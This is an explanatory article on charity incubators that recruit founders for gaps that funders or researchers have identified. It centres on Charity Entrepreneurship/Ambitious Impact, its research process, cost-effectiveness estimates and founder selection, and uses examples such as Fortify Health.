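# Incubating new organizations by recruiting founders for gaps that funders have identified

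## What does it mean to recruit founders for an idea someone else has chosen?

A charity incubator helps people start new charities. Many incubators select promising people and let them bring a plan. Some first decide which organization is missing, or have a funder decide, and then look for people to found it. The best-documented example is Charity Entrepreneurship (CE), run by the British charity Ambitious Impact (AIM). CE has launched about 50 charities, mostly in global health and animal welfare. Since 2020, several other groups have tried all or part of this approach in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) and AI safety.

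### From a wish list to two charities

CE grew out of a list of charities that did not yet exist, published by GiveWell, an American organization that searches for the charities that do the most good per dollar. By 2015, GiveWell had identified several health programmes that had good evidence behind them but no charity it could recommend to run them. Its blog post *Charities we'd like to see* (October 2015) listed these gaps, including immunization in places with low coverage and micronutrient fortification, which means adding vitamins and minerals to staple foods. GiveWell offered to consider supporting people who wanted to start such charities, and likened the post to a "request for startups". The EffectiveAltruism Newsletter (2015), which served the movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good, carried the list that month with the question "Are you the right person to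 set one up?"

Charity Science, a small Canadian group within that movement, took up the invitation. Four of its staff spent six months of 2016 on research, working mainly from GiveWell's list (Marcus A. Davis, 2016, *Charity Science*). The result was Charity Science Health, which would text parents in India when a child's vaccination was due. GiveWell had named immunization as a gap, giving the example of the Central African Republic, where only 49% of children had a measles vaccination. It had not proposed text messages or India, which the researchers chose themselves.

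Charity Science Health therefore began from a gap someone else had named, but it is not an example of recruiting founders, since the group that did the research also founded the charity.

Recruitment came a year later. The research had produced five ideas, and Charity Entrepreneurship, then a project of the Charity Science team, thought the remaining four were strong enough to deserve their own charities. Brendan Eappen, who had worked on a mental health programme in Peru, and Nikita Patel, who had worked in global health communications, took on iron and folic acid fortification. In a 2019 talk, Eappen credited Charity Science Health with encouraging them to start, giving them their first funding and mentoring them afterwards. This seed grant was $30,000, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Fortify Health*.

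Charity Science gave the two founders of Fortify Health a problem and a type of intervention, and the founders chose the country, the partners and the way of working. When they announced the project in October 2017, they had not yet settled on a location or a strategy. They were still weighing whether to lobby for mandatory fortification, monitor programmes that existed mostly on paper, or help small mills. They spent about four months on such questions, and by Eappen's account they felt sure of the gap only after meeting with organizations already working on fortification in India. They decided to install equipment in medium and large flour mills and supply the mix of iron and vitamins.

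In June 2018 GiveWell gave the new charity $295,217. GiveWell's *Fortify Health* (2018) put the chance that it would equip even one mill by May 2019 at 50%, and the chance that it would become one of GiveWell's recommended top charities by 2022 at 10%. The charity did much better than the first forecast implied. By 2021 it was working with seven mills, and over the next three years it expanded to 125. In *Podcast Episode 30*, recorded in May 2026, GiveWell estimated that its $8.2 million grant of 2021 had been about twice as cost-effective as projected, and announced a further $10 million. Some of that improvement came from changes to GiveWell's own model of the benefits, and GiveWell was evaluating its own grant. Still, mills and tonnes of flour are fairly hard facts. A more basic weakness of the case as evidence for the method is that people tell it because it is the most successful of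 the early ones.

### Who chooses what

An *incubator* helps people start an organization, while an *accelerator* helps an existing one grow. An incubator is *idea-first* if it, or its funder, chooses the idea and then recruits founders for it. It is *founder-first* if it selects people and lets them bring or find their own idea. A *foundry*, known in business as a venture studio, is an idea-first incubator that develops ideas in house and launches an organization for each.

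These arrangements vary in how much they leave for the founder to decide. At one extreme, a funder waits for applications and takes ideas as they come. At the other, a funder designs the organization and hires its leader.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the idea | Who designs the organization | Who leads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grant round | Applicant | Applicant | Applicant |
| Founder-first incubator | Founders | Founders, with advice | People the incubator selects |
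| Published gap or request | Funder, in outline | Applicant | Whoever responds |
| Idea-first incubator | Incubator | Founders, from the incubator's outline | People the incubator recruits |
| Foundry | Foundry | Mostly the foundry | People the foundry recruits |
| Funder-designed organization | Funder | Funder | A director the funder hires |

Accelerators are absent from the table because by the time they arrive somebody has already made these choices.

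GiveWell has worked at several points on the line. Its 2015 post was a published gap, and it still publishes them. GiveWell (2026) asked for organizations to run vaccination outreach in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria or Somalia, and for others to reduce anaemia in Africa. These gaps resemble the two that led to Charity Science Health and Fortify Health, but they specify locations. A July 2018 grant that appears in GiveWell's *Recent Incubation Grants* is much nearer the far end. GiveWell recommended $5.1 million for Evidence Action, an established charity, to set up a unit that would prototype, test and scale programmes that might become top charities. Because the unit would sit inside an existing charity, it would need staff and managers but not founders.

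Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) sits between these. It describes its first step as "We find you a high-impact charity idea", and uses a multi-stage research process to produce a short list for founders. *Announcing our 2023 Charity Ideas. Apply now!* (2023), for example, listed five ideas in biosecurity and large-scale global health for the summer 2023 programme. A foundry in the strict sense would launch every idea on its list, but CE lets founders choose, so some ideas may not be taken up. CE has sometimes offered an idea again in a later round.

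CE has not always chosen the idea before recruiting the founders, either. In its call for the 2022 and 2023 programmes, reposted by fundsforNGOs, CE "highly encouraged" applicants to take one of its top ideas but let them propose their own if it looked at least as promising. In CE's more recent application material, founders build a proposal around a "frontier problem", train for nine weeks and then spend three funded months developing their approach. If that becomes the norm, CE will give founders problems more often than finished plans. Eappen and Patel started from something similar in 2017, so this would be a smaller change than it sounds.

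### The reasoning for the method

The case for recruiting founders to a chosen idea can be put as four claims:

1. Research can find important gaps.
2. Nobody is filling those gaps.
3. Capable people exist who would start an organization but lack an idea.
4. Such people will work well on an idea they did not conceive.

All four rely on a division of labour. When Charity Entrepreneurship announced its yearly programme, it argued that a founder needs several rare skills and must also pick a good idea from a bewildering number of options, and that this ambiguity puts people off. If specialists choose the idea, people who are good at running organizations can concentrate on that. This could save founders a lot of work. Roughly 24 staff-months of research in 2016 yielded five ideas and, by the end of 2017, two charities.

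The argument depends on all four claims, and any of them could be false even if the others are true, so each needs its own evidence. The two early charities give some idea of which claims might be false.

Early estimates of how much good an idea will do tend to be rough, and are often too high. When GiveWell was considering its first grant to Charity Science Health, the charity estimated that it could save a life for about $2,000. GiveWell's *Charity Science* (2016) put the figure between $5,000 and $10,000, and by the time that page appeared the charity had raised its own estimate to around $4,500. GiveWell (2019) could not draw broad conclusions from the evidence on text-message reminders for vaccination, and rated the programme as about seven times as cost-effective as giving poor people cash. Charities that GiveWell already recommended could use a great deal more money about as cost-effectively.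 The researchers had found a real gap and a decent idea, but funding it was not clearly better than giving more to an existing charity.

In 2018 GiveWell knew of no other group that planned to fill the gap in wheat flour fortification in India, where only 7.6% of industrially milled wheat flour contained added nutrients, but it conceded that it had not reviewed the field comprehensively. Other groups in India were fortifying rice or distributing supplements, and GiveWell could not tell whether they had good reasons for preferring those approaches. A gap may be open because nobody has noticed it, or because the people who know the area best have looked at it and stayed away. Eappen also raised the possibility that established organizations might have made better use of the same people and money. An audience member at his talk suggested that a newcomer could displace work by the state. Eappen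 answered that founders have to check for this case by case, and he thought they should do so by talking to local organizations.

**Capable people without an idea.** CE says several people besides Eappen and Patel were keen to found charities on ideas like those it had researched, but it could support only two groups at the time. So such people seem to exist, though it is harder to say whether they are capable enough. GiveWell had reservations about both charities because their teams had little or no experience of the work they proposed to do. Eappen also asked himself whether he and Patel were good enough if the real experts were busy elsewhere. They dealt with this by hiring people in India who were older than Eappen and knew far more about the local setting. This seems to have served them well, but it depends on there being experienced people to hire.

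**Working on someone else's idea.** In this small sample, the founder working on someone else's idea showed more lasting commitment than the founders working on their own. Joey and Katherine Savoie, who founded Charity Science Health, had left its operations by 2019 to concentrate on CE, and GiveWell gave their departure as one of its reasons for ending support. Patel, who had taken up an idea from someone else's research, was still running Fortify Health in August 2023. Other founders have also taken up the Savoies' idea of vaccination reminders. GiveWell's *Suvita* records that Charity Science Health merged with Suvita, a vaccination charity from CE's 2019 programme that runs reminders in India. In April 2024 Notify Health, a separate charity from CE's programme, set out to do the same in Nigeria. GiveWell's *Notify Health* (2025) describes its work as building on Suvita's approach.

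None of this settles the matter, since people leave organizations for many reasons and the Savoies left to do more of the same kind of work. Some detachment may also help. GiveWell noted with approval in 2018 that Fortify Health's founders saw the project as an experiment and would close it if it fell well short of their goals. The same attitude could hurt a project that needs years of persistence before it shows results.

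### A short chronology

Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) counts its record as an incubator from 2018. By September 2019 it had reported recently running its first formal two-month programme, in London. For its first years it was a project of the Charity Science Foundation of Canada. *About CE* records that it became a registered charity in England and Wales in late 2021. In February 2024 the organization renamed itself Ambitious Impact but kept the old name for the programme.

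Attempts to apply the method to existential risk began outside CE in 2020. CE itself came closest to working on existential risk in February 2023, when it called for biosecurity founders. Incubators devoted to AI safety followed from 2024. There is far less agreement about which interventions work in AI safety than there is about vaccines or iron, and these incubators differ in whether they supply founders with an idea.

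Comparing programmes across these fields requires a measure of success that does not depend on the field. A *durable organization* is one that still operates three years after launch with funding beyond its seed grant. Outsiders can usually check this, but it is a test of survival, and an organization can pass it without doing much good. Fortify Health passes easily. Charity Science Health also passes, because in August 2019, three years after its launch, it was still sending reminders and had received a second GiveWell grant in that time. By then GiveWell had already decided to stop supporting it and had recommended a last grant of $214,425 to keep it going while it looked for other funders.

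## How does Charity Entrepreneurship decide which charities should exist?

In a research round, Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) narrows a few hundred ideas for new charities to two to four that it recommends to founders. In its annual report for the year to March 2025, CE described cutting about 240 ideas in global health and development to four, about 130 in farmed animal welfare to three, and about 240 on income and growth to four. It also reissued an older idea, kangaroo care (skin-to-skin contact for premature babies), for a total of 12 recommendations. The research team shrank to three full-time employees that year, and trainees on AIM's research course contributed to most of the income and growth recommendations.

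### From the long list to a recommendation

CE puts a time limit on each stage of a round and adapts the stages to the subject. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2023-2024* gives these figures:

| Stage | What the researchers do | Hours | Ideas left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Design | Choose metrics and a benchmark, read about the field | 30, plus 30 per person | – |
| 1. Long list | Collect ideas from experts, organizations and reading | 50 | 150–400 |
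| 2. Quick scoring | Rate every idea twice | 120 | about 50 |
| 3. Sorting | Check evidence, ways to fail and rough cost-effectiveness | 130 | about 15 |
| 4. Interviews | Talk to experts, test the main objections | 150 | about 10 |
| 5. Deep reports | Research the best 5–10 ideas in full | 700–900 | 2–4 |
| 6. Write-up | Polish the reports, add notes for founders | 5–30 | 2–4 |

The deep reports take up about 60% of the hours, but most ideas get far less attention. In the quick scoring, two researchers separately spend 2 to 12 minutes rating each idea, then meet to decide. This stage eliminates about three-quarters of the list. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research* sums up the approach as "Ideas that we can't discredit move forward". That description fits the later stages better, because 12 minutes is enough to form a doubt about an idea but rarely enough to discredit it. CE also has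 almost no way to find out that it rejected a good idea, whereas it can find out that it recommended a bad one because the charity will struggle.

Researchers spend about an hour and a half on each surviving idea. They look for evidence, such as randomized trials or places where the intervention already works, and drop the weakest fifth. They score the ways each remaining idea could fail to become a successful charity and make a first estimate of its cost-effectiveness. Then they interview at least one expert per idea and list up to six considerations that could rule it out. Charity Entrepreneurship does not simply defer to the experts, and its *Expert View* warns that human judgement often suffers from cognitive biases.

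A deep report traces each step from the charity's work to its effect on people or animals, compares possible countries, and assesses whether there is room for a new charity. It includes a full cost-effectiveness model and is reviewed by experts. The team then applies five criteria in order of priority. First, an idea must exceed a bar for cost-effectiveness, which for global health policy was five times the level of the Against Malaria Foundation (a charity that distributes bed nets) and GiveWell's other top charities. The team then considers the quality of the evidence, the number of ways a new charity could fail, variety among the recommendations and, last, the highest expected value. This order should help to keep out ideas that look good only because of one very large number in the model.

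### How the weighted factor model works

A weighted factor model is a table that scores each idea on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Charity Entrepreneurship spent one month of an early six-month project choosing the criteria and weights. It gave the most weight to cost-effectiveness, flexibility and scalability, less to strength of evidence, and little to logistics. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model* describes the four groups of criteria it had settled on by 2019–20: the strength of the idea, the difficulty of execution, limiting factors such as scarce funding or talent, and side effects.

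Suppose that researchers are comparing a campaign for tobacco taxes with a programme of home visits to newborn babies. They score both out of ten. (The ideas, scores and weights here are invented.)

| Criterion | Weight | Tobacco tax | Home visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Strength of evidence | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Ease of execution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| **Total** | | **65** | **63** |
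| **Total if evidence has a weight of 4** | | **69** | **71** |

The tax campaign wins at first, with 45 + 12 + 8 = 65 points against 25 + 24 + 14 = 63. If the researchers raise the weight on evidence from 3 to 4, home visits win by 71 to 69, even though nobody has learned anything new about either idea. When two ideas score this closely, the ranking mostly reflects the weights the researchers chose before they began. The table shows those weights, so someone who disagrees can change them and see how the ranking responds.

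Real models have to combine numbers on very different scales, such as a score out of ten and a population in millions. *Your tools aren't perfect* works through an example in which the raw figures for potential scale were so large that the other columns stopped mattering. CE's solution is to convert each figure into a z-score, which shows how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average for the list:

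z = (idea's figure − average of all ideas) ÷ standard deviation

This also corrects for a researcher who gives a wide range of scores on one criterion and only fours and fives on another, which would otherwise give the first criterion more influence. However, it makes an idea's total depend on which other ideas are on the list.

CE likes weighted factor models partly because each criterion can add only a limited amount to the total. In a cost-effectiveness calculation, by contrast, a vast number of animals multiplied by a tiny chance of success can still produce a vast result. But the same limit lets high scores on some criteria hide a fatally low score on another. With the weights above, an idea that scored 10 for cost-effectiveness, 10 for evidence and 0 for ease of execution would total 80 and beat both rivals, although no one could carry it out. *Weighted factor models* therefore recommends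 a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so a very low score sharply reduces the result. CE's separate check on ways to fail can also catch some of these ideas.

CE concedes that the model is rigid, that it can make judgements look like measurements, and that there may be a good reason few others use it so formally. In 2019–20, CE expected the model to determine between a quarter and a half of the final decision. The rest would depend on expert views, a cost-effectiveness estimate and looser reasoning it calls informed consideration.

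### How CE arrives at dollars per DALY

A cost-effectiveness estimate divides what a charity would spend by the good it would do. To make one, Charity Entrepreneurship has a researcher gather the main parameters in a spreadsheet, using more of them, and more outside sources, as the time allowed increases. For a charity that campaigns for a law, the calculation is in outline:

cost per DALY = charity's spending ÷ (increase in the chance that the law passes × DALYs averted if it does)

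CE's recommendations from its 2022 research included a charity to promote subscription models for new antimicrobials. Under these models, a government pays a drug company a fixed fee for access to a new drug, regardless of how much of it doctors use. This gives companies a reason to develop drugs that should be kept in reserve. CE modelled the effect of campaigning for the PASTEUR Act, a US bill to introduce such a scheme. In one version of the analysis, advocacy raised the bill's chance of passing from 7.5% to 20%, and in another, from 10% to 17.5%.

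Ben Stewart, a reader, questioned these increases in a comment on *Rigorously prioritizing the top health security (biosecurity) ideas*, a post by a CE staff member under the pseudonym weeatquince (2023). Stewart cited a 2020 estimate that professional lobbying adds about 2.5 percentage points, and a London School of Economics study that put the average at 0.05 points. He thought a new charity would probably do worse than professionals. But he found that the idea would still cost only $35 per DALY with an effect of what he wrote as "0.03 percentage point".

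CE's own result can be calculated from this figure, but it is unclear whether Stewart's 0.03 means three percentage points or 0.03 of a point. He may have meant three points, because a spreadsheet that stores 7.5 points as 0.075 would store three points as 0.03. If so, and if the other inputs stay fixed, CE's increase of 7.5 points in the chance of success implies about $14 per DALY, and its increase of 12.5 points implies about $8. If he meant 0.03 of a point, CE's inputs imply 8 to 14 cents. The first reading is more plausible, because AIM later described an estimate of $1 per DALY as among the most impressive it had ever modelled. The result is very sensitive to the increase in the chance of success. On the first reading, an increase of only 0.05 points would raise the cost to about $2,100 per DALY.

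The CE staff member, weeatquince, replied that the 7.5 points were "guesswork", based on intuition and on case studies mostly from outside the United States. These included CE's reviews of road safety campaigns (84 cases, 48% successful) and food fortification campaigns (62 cases, 47% successful). CE had scaled down both success rates for its own estimates, and usually put the chance of policy success between 5% and 40%. The staff member added that a charity does best by pushing for policies that might happen anyway, where a small effort can change the odds a lot.

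These case studies are weaker support than they look. They record how often campaigns succeeded, but the model depends on how much a charity's campaign raises the chance that a law passes, and some laws would pass without one. The critics' numbers are not much better. Matt Lerner, who wrote the 2020 estimate, said in the discussion that his 2.5% was illustrative and rested on a rough sense of the literature. Stewart found the reply thorough and did not press the point.

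The same kind of guess matters well beyond antimicrobials. CE's lowest recent cost estimates are mostly for policy work: $1 per DALY for salt reduction in Indonesia, under $4 for better welfare spending in Indian states, $8 for road safety and $12 for regulating the recycling of lead-acid batteries. CE put training for brick kiln owners in South Asia at $150 to $320 per DALY. Recent research had found that such training cuts emissions by around 20%. Policy work may really be this much cheaper, since one law can reach a whole country, but the policy estimates also depend on this guess, which is the hardest input to check.

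Dollars per DALY are not CE's only criterion either. It estimated that the brick kiln idea would also prevent carbon emissions for $1.60 to $4.70 a tonne. Samantha Kagel, AIM's chief executive since December 2025, told the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in an interview that an idea with benefits in two fields may be worth launching even if it misses the bar in both (Coefficient Giving, *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits*, 2026). For animals, AIM uses a different unit, the suffering-adjusted day, and comparing it with DALYs requires a further judgement about how much animals matter.

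### From a report to a charity, and back to the list

In 2022 Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) recommended a charity that would persuade governments to spend foreign aid better. CE's *Effective Foreign Aid Advocacy* argues that governments already spend large sums on development, and some programmes achieve much more than others with the same money, so small shifts in spending could do a lot of good. Founders launched the Center for Effective Aid Policy to pursue the idea, but it closed in 2024.

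In its 2022 call for applicants, Charity Entrepreneurship reassured people that they did not need to be experts to take part in its training, and gave Fortify Health and the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) as examples. This seems to have been wrong for foreign aid. In *Introducing the Specialist Founder Track of Charity Entrepreneurship Incubation Program* (2026), Ambitious Impact blamed the closure on the difficulty of persuading aid agencies as outsiders without existing relationships. It proposed the same idea again, this time for people who had spent years in or around a government aid agency. It listed at least ten promising countries, including Japan, Spain, Italy, South Korea and New Zealand, and estimated that a single early policy win could avert a DALY for $60 to $314.

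AIM thinks the idea could still work with a different founder. That may be right, and AIM cites groups such as Langsikt and Results Canada that have made progress with suitable people. But the charity might also have closed because aid agencies are hard for anyone to influence, and one failure isn't enough to show which explanation is correct. In either case, CE should in principle have caught the problem during screening. Its weighted factor model already included questions about how rare the necessary skills would be.

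The other idea on the specialist track is advocacy to reduce salt in processed food, the source of the $1 estimate for Indonesia. AIM had offered it to five cohorts in a row without finding founders. In March 2026 AIM still listed salt among the ideas for the ordinary September cohort, but three weeks later it moved the idea to the specialist track. AIM now wants someone who has worked in or alongside a health ministry, food regulator or public health authority and has contacts in one of the target countries.

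Specialists apply to start one named charity and join the programme only if AIM thinks they fit. Charity Entrepreneurship expects "very few" applicants to have the expertise, experience or connections required, according to its *Specialist Founder Track*. It says the ideas meet its usual standard, but it keeps them out of the regular round because so much depends on the founders. AIM expects to pair a specialist with a generalist in most cases, though it is open to two specialists or a solo founder. It will not launch the charity if nobody suitable applies.

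Five attempts to recruit founders for the salt idea failed, despite a very favorable estimate. This is some evidence against the assumption that capable founders are waiting for an idea, which is clearly false for some ideas.

Other ideas go unused for more ordinary reasons. Ambitious Impact's *CEIP Sept 2026* (2026) mentions that some address problems participants rarely see, such as high blood pressure among older people in middle-income countries. It also mentions practical obstacles, group dynamics, and potential co-founders who suit a different idea. AIM often carries these ideas over to later cohorts. For the February 2026 cohort, it again offered two animal welfare ideas from the 2024 research, cage-free egg campaigns in the Middle East and reducing bone fractures in hens.

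AIM also recommends ideas that have already produced a charity. Ansh, which CE helped start, trains hospital staff in India to provide kangaroo care. AIM reconsidered the idea in late 2024 and recommended it again, and Kagel says it has since launched another organization to do this in Nigeria. Charity Entrepreneurship announced a kangaroo care charity called First Embrace in December 2025. In the year to March 2025, AIM introduced a standard method for reconsidering live recommendations. Returning to such ideas is a sensible use of a small research team, because running a charity tests an idea far better than writing another report.

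An idea can also return after missing the final list. During the income and growth round that ended in January 2025, researchers looked at loans to smallholder farmers secured by the item the farmer buys. AIM didn't recommend the idea until the following financial year, when it estimated a cost of $12 for each doubling of someone's consumption.

At least seven of the 12 recommendations from the year to March 2025 had led to a charity by the end of the 2025 cohorts that followed, counting First Embrace. Kagel says that roughly a quarter of the organizations depart from AIM's initial guidance, for example by revising how the charity is supposed to achieve its effect.

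### When applicants bring their own ideas

Ambitious Impact (AIM) treats applicants who have their own charity ideas differently from round to round. In the year to March 2025, its researchers set up a more structured way to help recruiters assess these ideas. For the September 2026 cohort, AIM accepted only people who did not already have their own idea for a global health and development organization. For the philanthropy round that summer, however, Charity Entrepreneurship expected more participants than usual to bring their own ideas, and gave them a separate form for proposing one.

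The difference makes sense if CE trusts its research more in some fields than in others. In global health, it has hundreds of assessed ideas, a benchmark and a backlog of unused recommendations, so a newcomer's plan has a lot to beat. It had much less of this for philanthropy.

### Themed rounds for philanthropy and animals

AIM scheduled the philanthropy round for June and July 2026. Ambitious Impact's *Want to start a Philanthropic Organization?* (2025) gives a target of roughly three to five new organizations. The main reason for choosing philanthropy, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Impactful Philanthropy*, is that funders set many of the trends the rest of the charitable sector follows. CE also said it had seen promising gaps while running its course for grantmakers. Joey Savoie, who led much of the thinking, favoured a conference on effective grantmaking, a fund for incubators,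 dessert events and a version of the television show *Shark Tank* for charities. CE had not yet recommended any specific idea when it advertised the round. It seems to have chosen the theme more by experience and judgement than by a process like the funnel described above.

The animals-only round will run from February 2027. Making AIM's case for it in *Why now might be the best time ever*, Alexander and Boddy (2026) explained that shortages of talented founders and mid-stage funding had limited AIM to about two to four new animal charities a year, and that both shortages were easing. One large animal welfare fund had received more money in six months than in the previous six years. Meanwhile, advocates had already pursued the interventions with the best evidence hard, such as campaigns for cage-free eggs, and there were few clear candidates to follow them.

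For this round AIM's researchers are assessing more than 100 of the "frontier problems" that most founders will get in place of a finished plan. According to Ambitious Impact's *AIM's new approach to incubating for the animals*, the researchers judge each problem on five factors:

- how much good a solution could do
- whether the economics allow a cost-effective solution
- the strength of the underlying evidence
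- who would support or oppose a solution
- whether several plausible solutions are already in view

One example is how to bring technology that identifies a chick's sex before it hatches to large egg producers in Asia, which kill billions of day-old male chicks. Another is honeybee welfare, which AIM would like a dedicated organization to work on.

AIM gives two reasons for the change. Animal welfare has far fewer well-tested interventions that nobody is pursuing yet, and AIM suspects that some strong founders stayed away because they wanted to find the solution themselves. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Launch a charity that could transform animal welfare* still promises some fully specified ideas to people who prefer them.

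AIM describes the round as a test of its long-held hypothesis that focused rounds produce more field-leading organizations. But AIM is changing the research, curriculum, stipends and programme management at the same time, and has added a three-month exploration phase, so if the charities do unusually well, nobody will be able to tell which change was responsible.

### Existential risk and AI safety

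CE has researched existential risk once, in the 2022 round on health security that produced the antimicrobial idea. It defined health security broadly, as anything that reduces the danger of acute public health events, from natural to engineered pandemics. The long list had about 150 interventions and about 30 technologies.

CE's staff held a wide range of views about existential risk. According to weeatquince, they generally thought preventing extinction was worthwhile but doubted that anyone could identify the biggest future risks by reasoning about technologies that do not exist yet. They were also sceptical of any organization without a clear way to measure its impact. CE therefore looked for ideas that would both reduce catastrophic risk and measurably improve health in the short run. In its models, CE counted lives saved over the next 50 years, because it assumed that what prevents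 many deaths in that period will often help against extreme risks too.

The team had less data than in global health, so it consulted more experts, at more stages, and spent more time mapping how interventions might prevent a pandemic. It made two recommendations, neither of which quite combined the two aims. The antimicrobial charity would mainly improve health in the near term. The other charity would press for academic guidelines to limit dual-use research of concern, meaning biological research with legitimate purposes whose results could also cause a catastrophe. The team was excited by a third idea, developing rapid tests and protective equipment, but doubted that CE was the right group to launch it.

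Critics thought the round had missed some of the worst risks. John Halstead pointed to the falling cost of gene synthesis, which could give many more people access to biological weapons. The CE staff member conceded that the team had not looked into it and might have missed something. Stewart asked for the source of the estimate of future deaths from dual-use research, which appeared to assume one pandemic in 50 years, killing 80 million people, or an average of 1.6 million a year. He also asked whether the model included deliberate misuse, and suggested that if it did not, adding it might change CE's verdict on ideas it had rejected. Charity Entrepreneurship called the process "exploratory and rigorous, but not comprehensive" in a tracker of the round's ideas.

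Charity Entrepreneurship has since written a founder profile for the dual-use idea that resembles the profiles on the specialist track. *Preventing pandemic risks from dual-use research* calls for a respected scientist and a senior policy professional, both alert to the danger of spreading hazardous information. The page looks unfinished, as its subtitle belongs to the foreign aid idea. AIM did not include the dual-use idea in the two it advertised for specialists in 2026.

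After the 2022 round, the staff member thought CE was unlikely to choose another subject related to existential risk soon, because it would want to see how the first charities fared. AIM's accounts of its later rounds cover health, animals, income, climate and philanthropy, and none describes a search for AI safety ideas.

CE appears to have settled on not working on AI. In October 2023 someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?* Savoie, who was then running CE, answered that it did not expect to work on AI however much funding was available, and that it had turned down many offers of funding to do so. *Ambitious Impact launches a for profit accelerator instead* includes his remark that no one on CE's staff named AI as their top cause. He attributed this to something close to "epistemic scepticism", which he shared. Training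 for Good, which CE incubated, later ran two fellowships related to AI, but it had not started out with that focus.

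## How are founders selected, paired and funded?

Eight people founded four charities through the Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) programme in the second half of 2025. Applications closed on 24 March and the programme ran from 11 August to 3 October, according to the dates Charity Entrepreneurship advertised. On 11 December Ambitious Impact (2025), in *Announcing four new charities!*, introduced the results:

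- First Embrace, which will set up kangaroo care wards in Nigerian hospitals
- Better Season Project, which will help Kenyan savings cooperatives offer farmers loans secured on the water tanks they buy
- Opal Health, which will run village groups in Uganda to make pregnancy and birth safer
- Better Futures Guide, which will recommend charities that raise poor people's incomes

At least three of the four started from ideas that AIM's researchers had recommended. The founders had less than nine months between the application deadline and the announcement to win a place, find a partner, settle on an idea and raise their first funding.

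### Getting a place

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Apply* sets out five stages, which take an applicant about eight hours in all:

| Stage | What the applicant does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written application | Answers multiple-choice questions and two short questions, and sends a CV | 30 minutes |
| 2. First test task | Compares their own best career options | 3 hours |
| 3. Recorded interview | Answers general and situational questions | 30 minutes |
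| 4. Second test task | Responds to one to three prompts that test for traits a founder needs | 3 hours |
| 5. In-depth interview | Talks to CE about behaviour, preferences and use of evidence | 60 minutes |

One version of the first form also contained personality questions, and Charity Entrepreneurship promised feedback on strengths and weaknesses to everyone who completed it.

In a question session, Charity Entrepreneurship (2022) said it started with about 3,000 applications, of which perhaps 80% were speculative, from people who did not really understand what CE does. Two or three hundred candidates were relevant, and about 20 of them would get in, which is less than 1% of all applicants but 7% to 10% of the relevant ones. In its first formal round, in 2019, CE accepted 17 of 145 applicants, or 12%, so the odds for a serious applicant had worsened much less than the raw total suggests.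 CE still described cutting thousands of applications to 10–20 participants per programme in its report for the year to March 2025.

In *Who Is a Good Fit for a Career in Nonprofit Entrepreneurship?*, Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) emphasizes whether someone has started things, such as a conference or a student group, and whether they have excelled at something, such as debating or a musical instrument. It does not look for a particular degree or career. CE also wants people who revise their views in response to evidence, care about helping as many people as possible wherever they live, and work hard without supervision. It worries about arrogance, perfectionism and an unwillingness to learn outside one's own field. CE based this list on interviews and case studies.

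In 2019, applicants familiar with effective altruism, the movement CE grew out of, were also more likely to be accepted. Of the people CE accepted, 88% rated their familiarity as high or very high, compared with 46% of all applicants. CE accepted none of the 30% of applicants who rated theirs as low or none. CE thought members of the movement cared more about impact and better understood ideas such as cost-effectiveness. The selectors may also have preferred people who reasoned the way they did. AIM now wants to recruit beyond the movement, partly through the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages professionals to move into socially useful careers.

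### Can CE tell who will succeed?

In *Tips for people considering starting new incubators*, Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) staff say that founders are consistently the strongest factor in how well a charity does, and that the top 20% of founders usually generate most of the impact. They explain that a charity involves hundreds of choices and a few wrong ones can ruin it. CE therefore doubts that doubling its intake would double its impact. It guessed that going from 30 founders to 50 might raise its net impact by only a fifth.

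CE also claims that it can spot these people in advance. Asked how easy that was, a staff member replied in a comment that the vetting system was "about 0.7 correlated with charity outcomes two years later". If so, vetting scores would account for about half of the variation in outcomes. This would be remarkable, particularly because people with low scores never become founders, and a correlation usually weakens when it covers only people who passed the test.

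The comment gives no method, sample size or definition of a good outcome. CE had few charities old enough to include. If there were 15, a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.9. The outcomes also may not have been independent of the scores. In 2022 CE was judging its charities with its own cost-effectiveness models, and said it hoped eventually to have an outside organization evaluate each one two years after founding. If staff who had rated a founder highly also estimated how well that founder's charity was doing, their expectations could easily have biased the estimate.

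CE published more detail about its 2019 selection. Acceptance had a correlation of about 0.59 with interview scores and about 0.47 with test scores. Since CE used the scores to decide whom to accept, these correlations mostly show how much each score counted. Interview and test scores were only weakly correlated with each other (about 0.2), which CE took as a sign that they measured different abilities. That may be right, but noisy scoring would also produce a weak correlation.

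Even if founders are the strongest predictor, the idea-first approach may still be worthwhile, because ideas could matter a lot without CE's data showing it. Nearly every charity in the data began with an idea that had survived months of screening, so the ideas probably differ in quality much less than ideas in general do. Founders might look less important in a sample that included bad ideas.

As with ideas, CE is unlikely to notice when it rejects a good founder. The founder of Access to Medicines Initiative, which keeps contraceptives in stock at public clinics in Nigeria, thinks CE errs on the side of rejecting good applicants. *How I got accepted into AIM's Charity Entrepreneurship* describes how this founder got in as a third-year university student with no global health experience, after applying past the deadline. Someone who was accepted is not well placed to judge this, but a comment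 under the post gives a possible example. The commenter never got onto the programme, took a job at one of its charities instead, and now leads that charity.

### Eight weeks of working with strangers

Participants prepare for the programme with a 400-page handbook and weekly video calls from about six weeks beforehand, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's (CE's) *How It Works*. They spend the first five weeks, three online and two in London, finding a co-founder and an idea. In the last three weeks, each pair writes a funding proposal. CE covers travel to London and has paid stipends of around £2,000 a month, adjusted to need. For the animal welfare round in February 2027, Ambitious Impact is offering stipends from $5,000 a month.

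Most of the work consists of joint projects, 42 of them in the version described in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Incubation Program*. Each project produces a draft of something a charity would need, such as a budget, a comparison of possible countries, or a theory of change, which sets out how the charity's actions are supposed to lead to its effects. In one project, participants draft an agreement on how two co-founders will work together. Participants learn to use these tools while finding out which ideas they like and whom they like working with.

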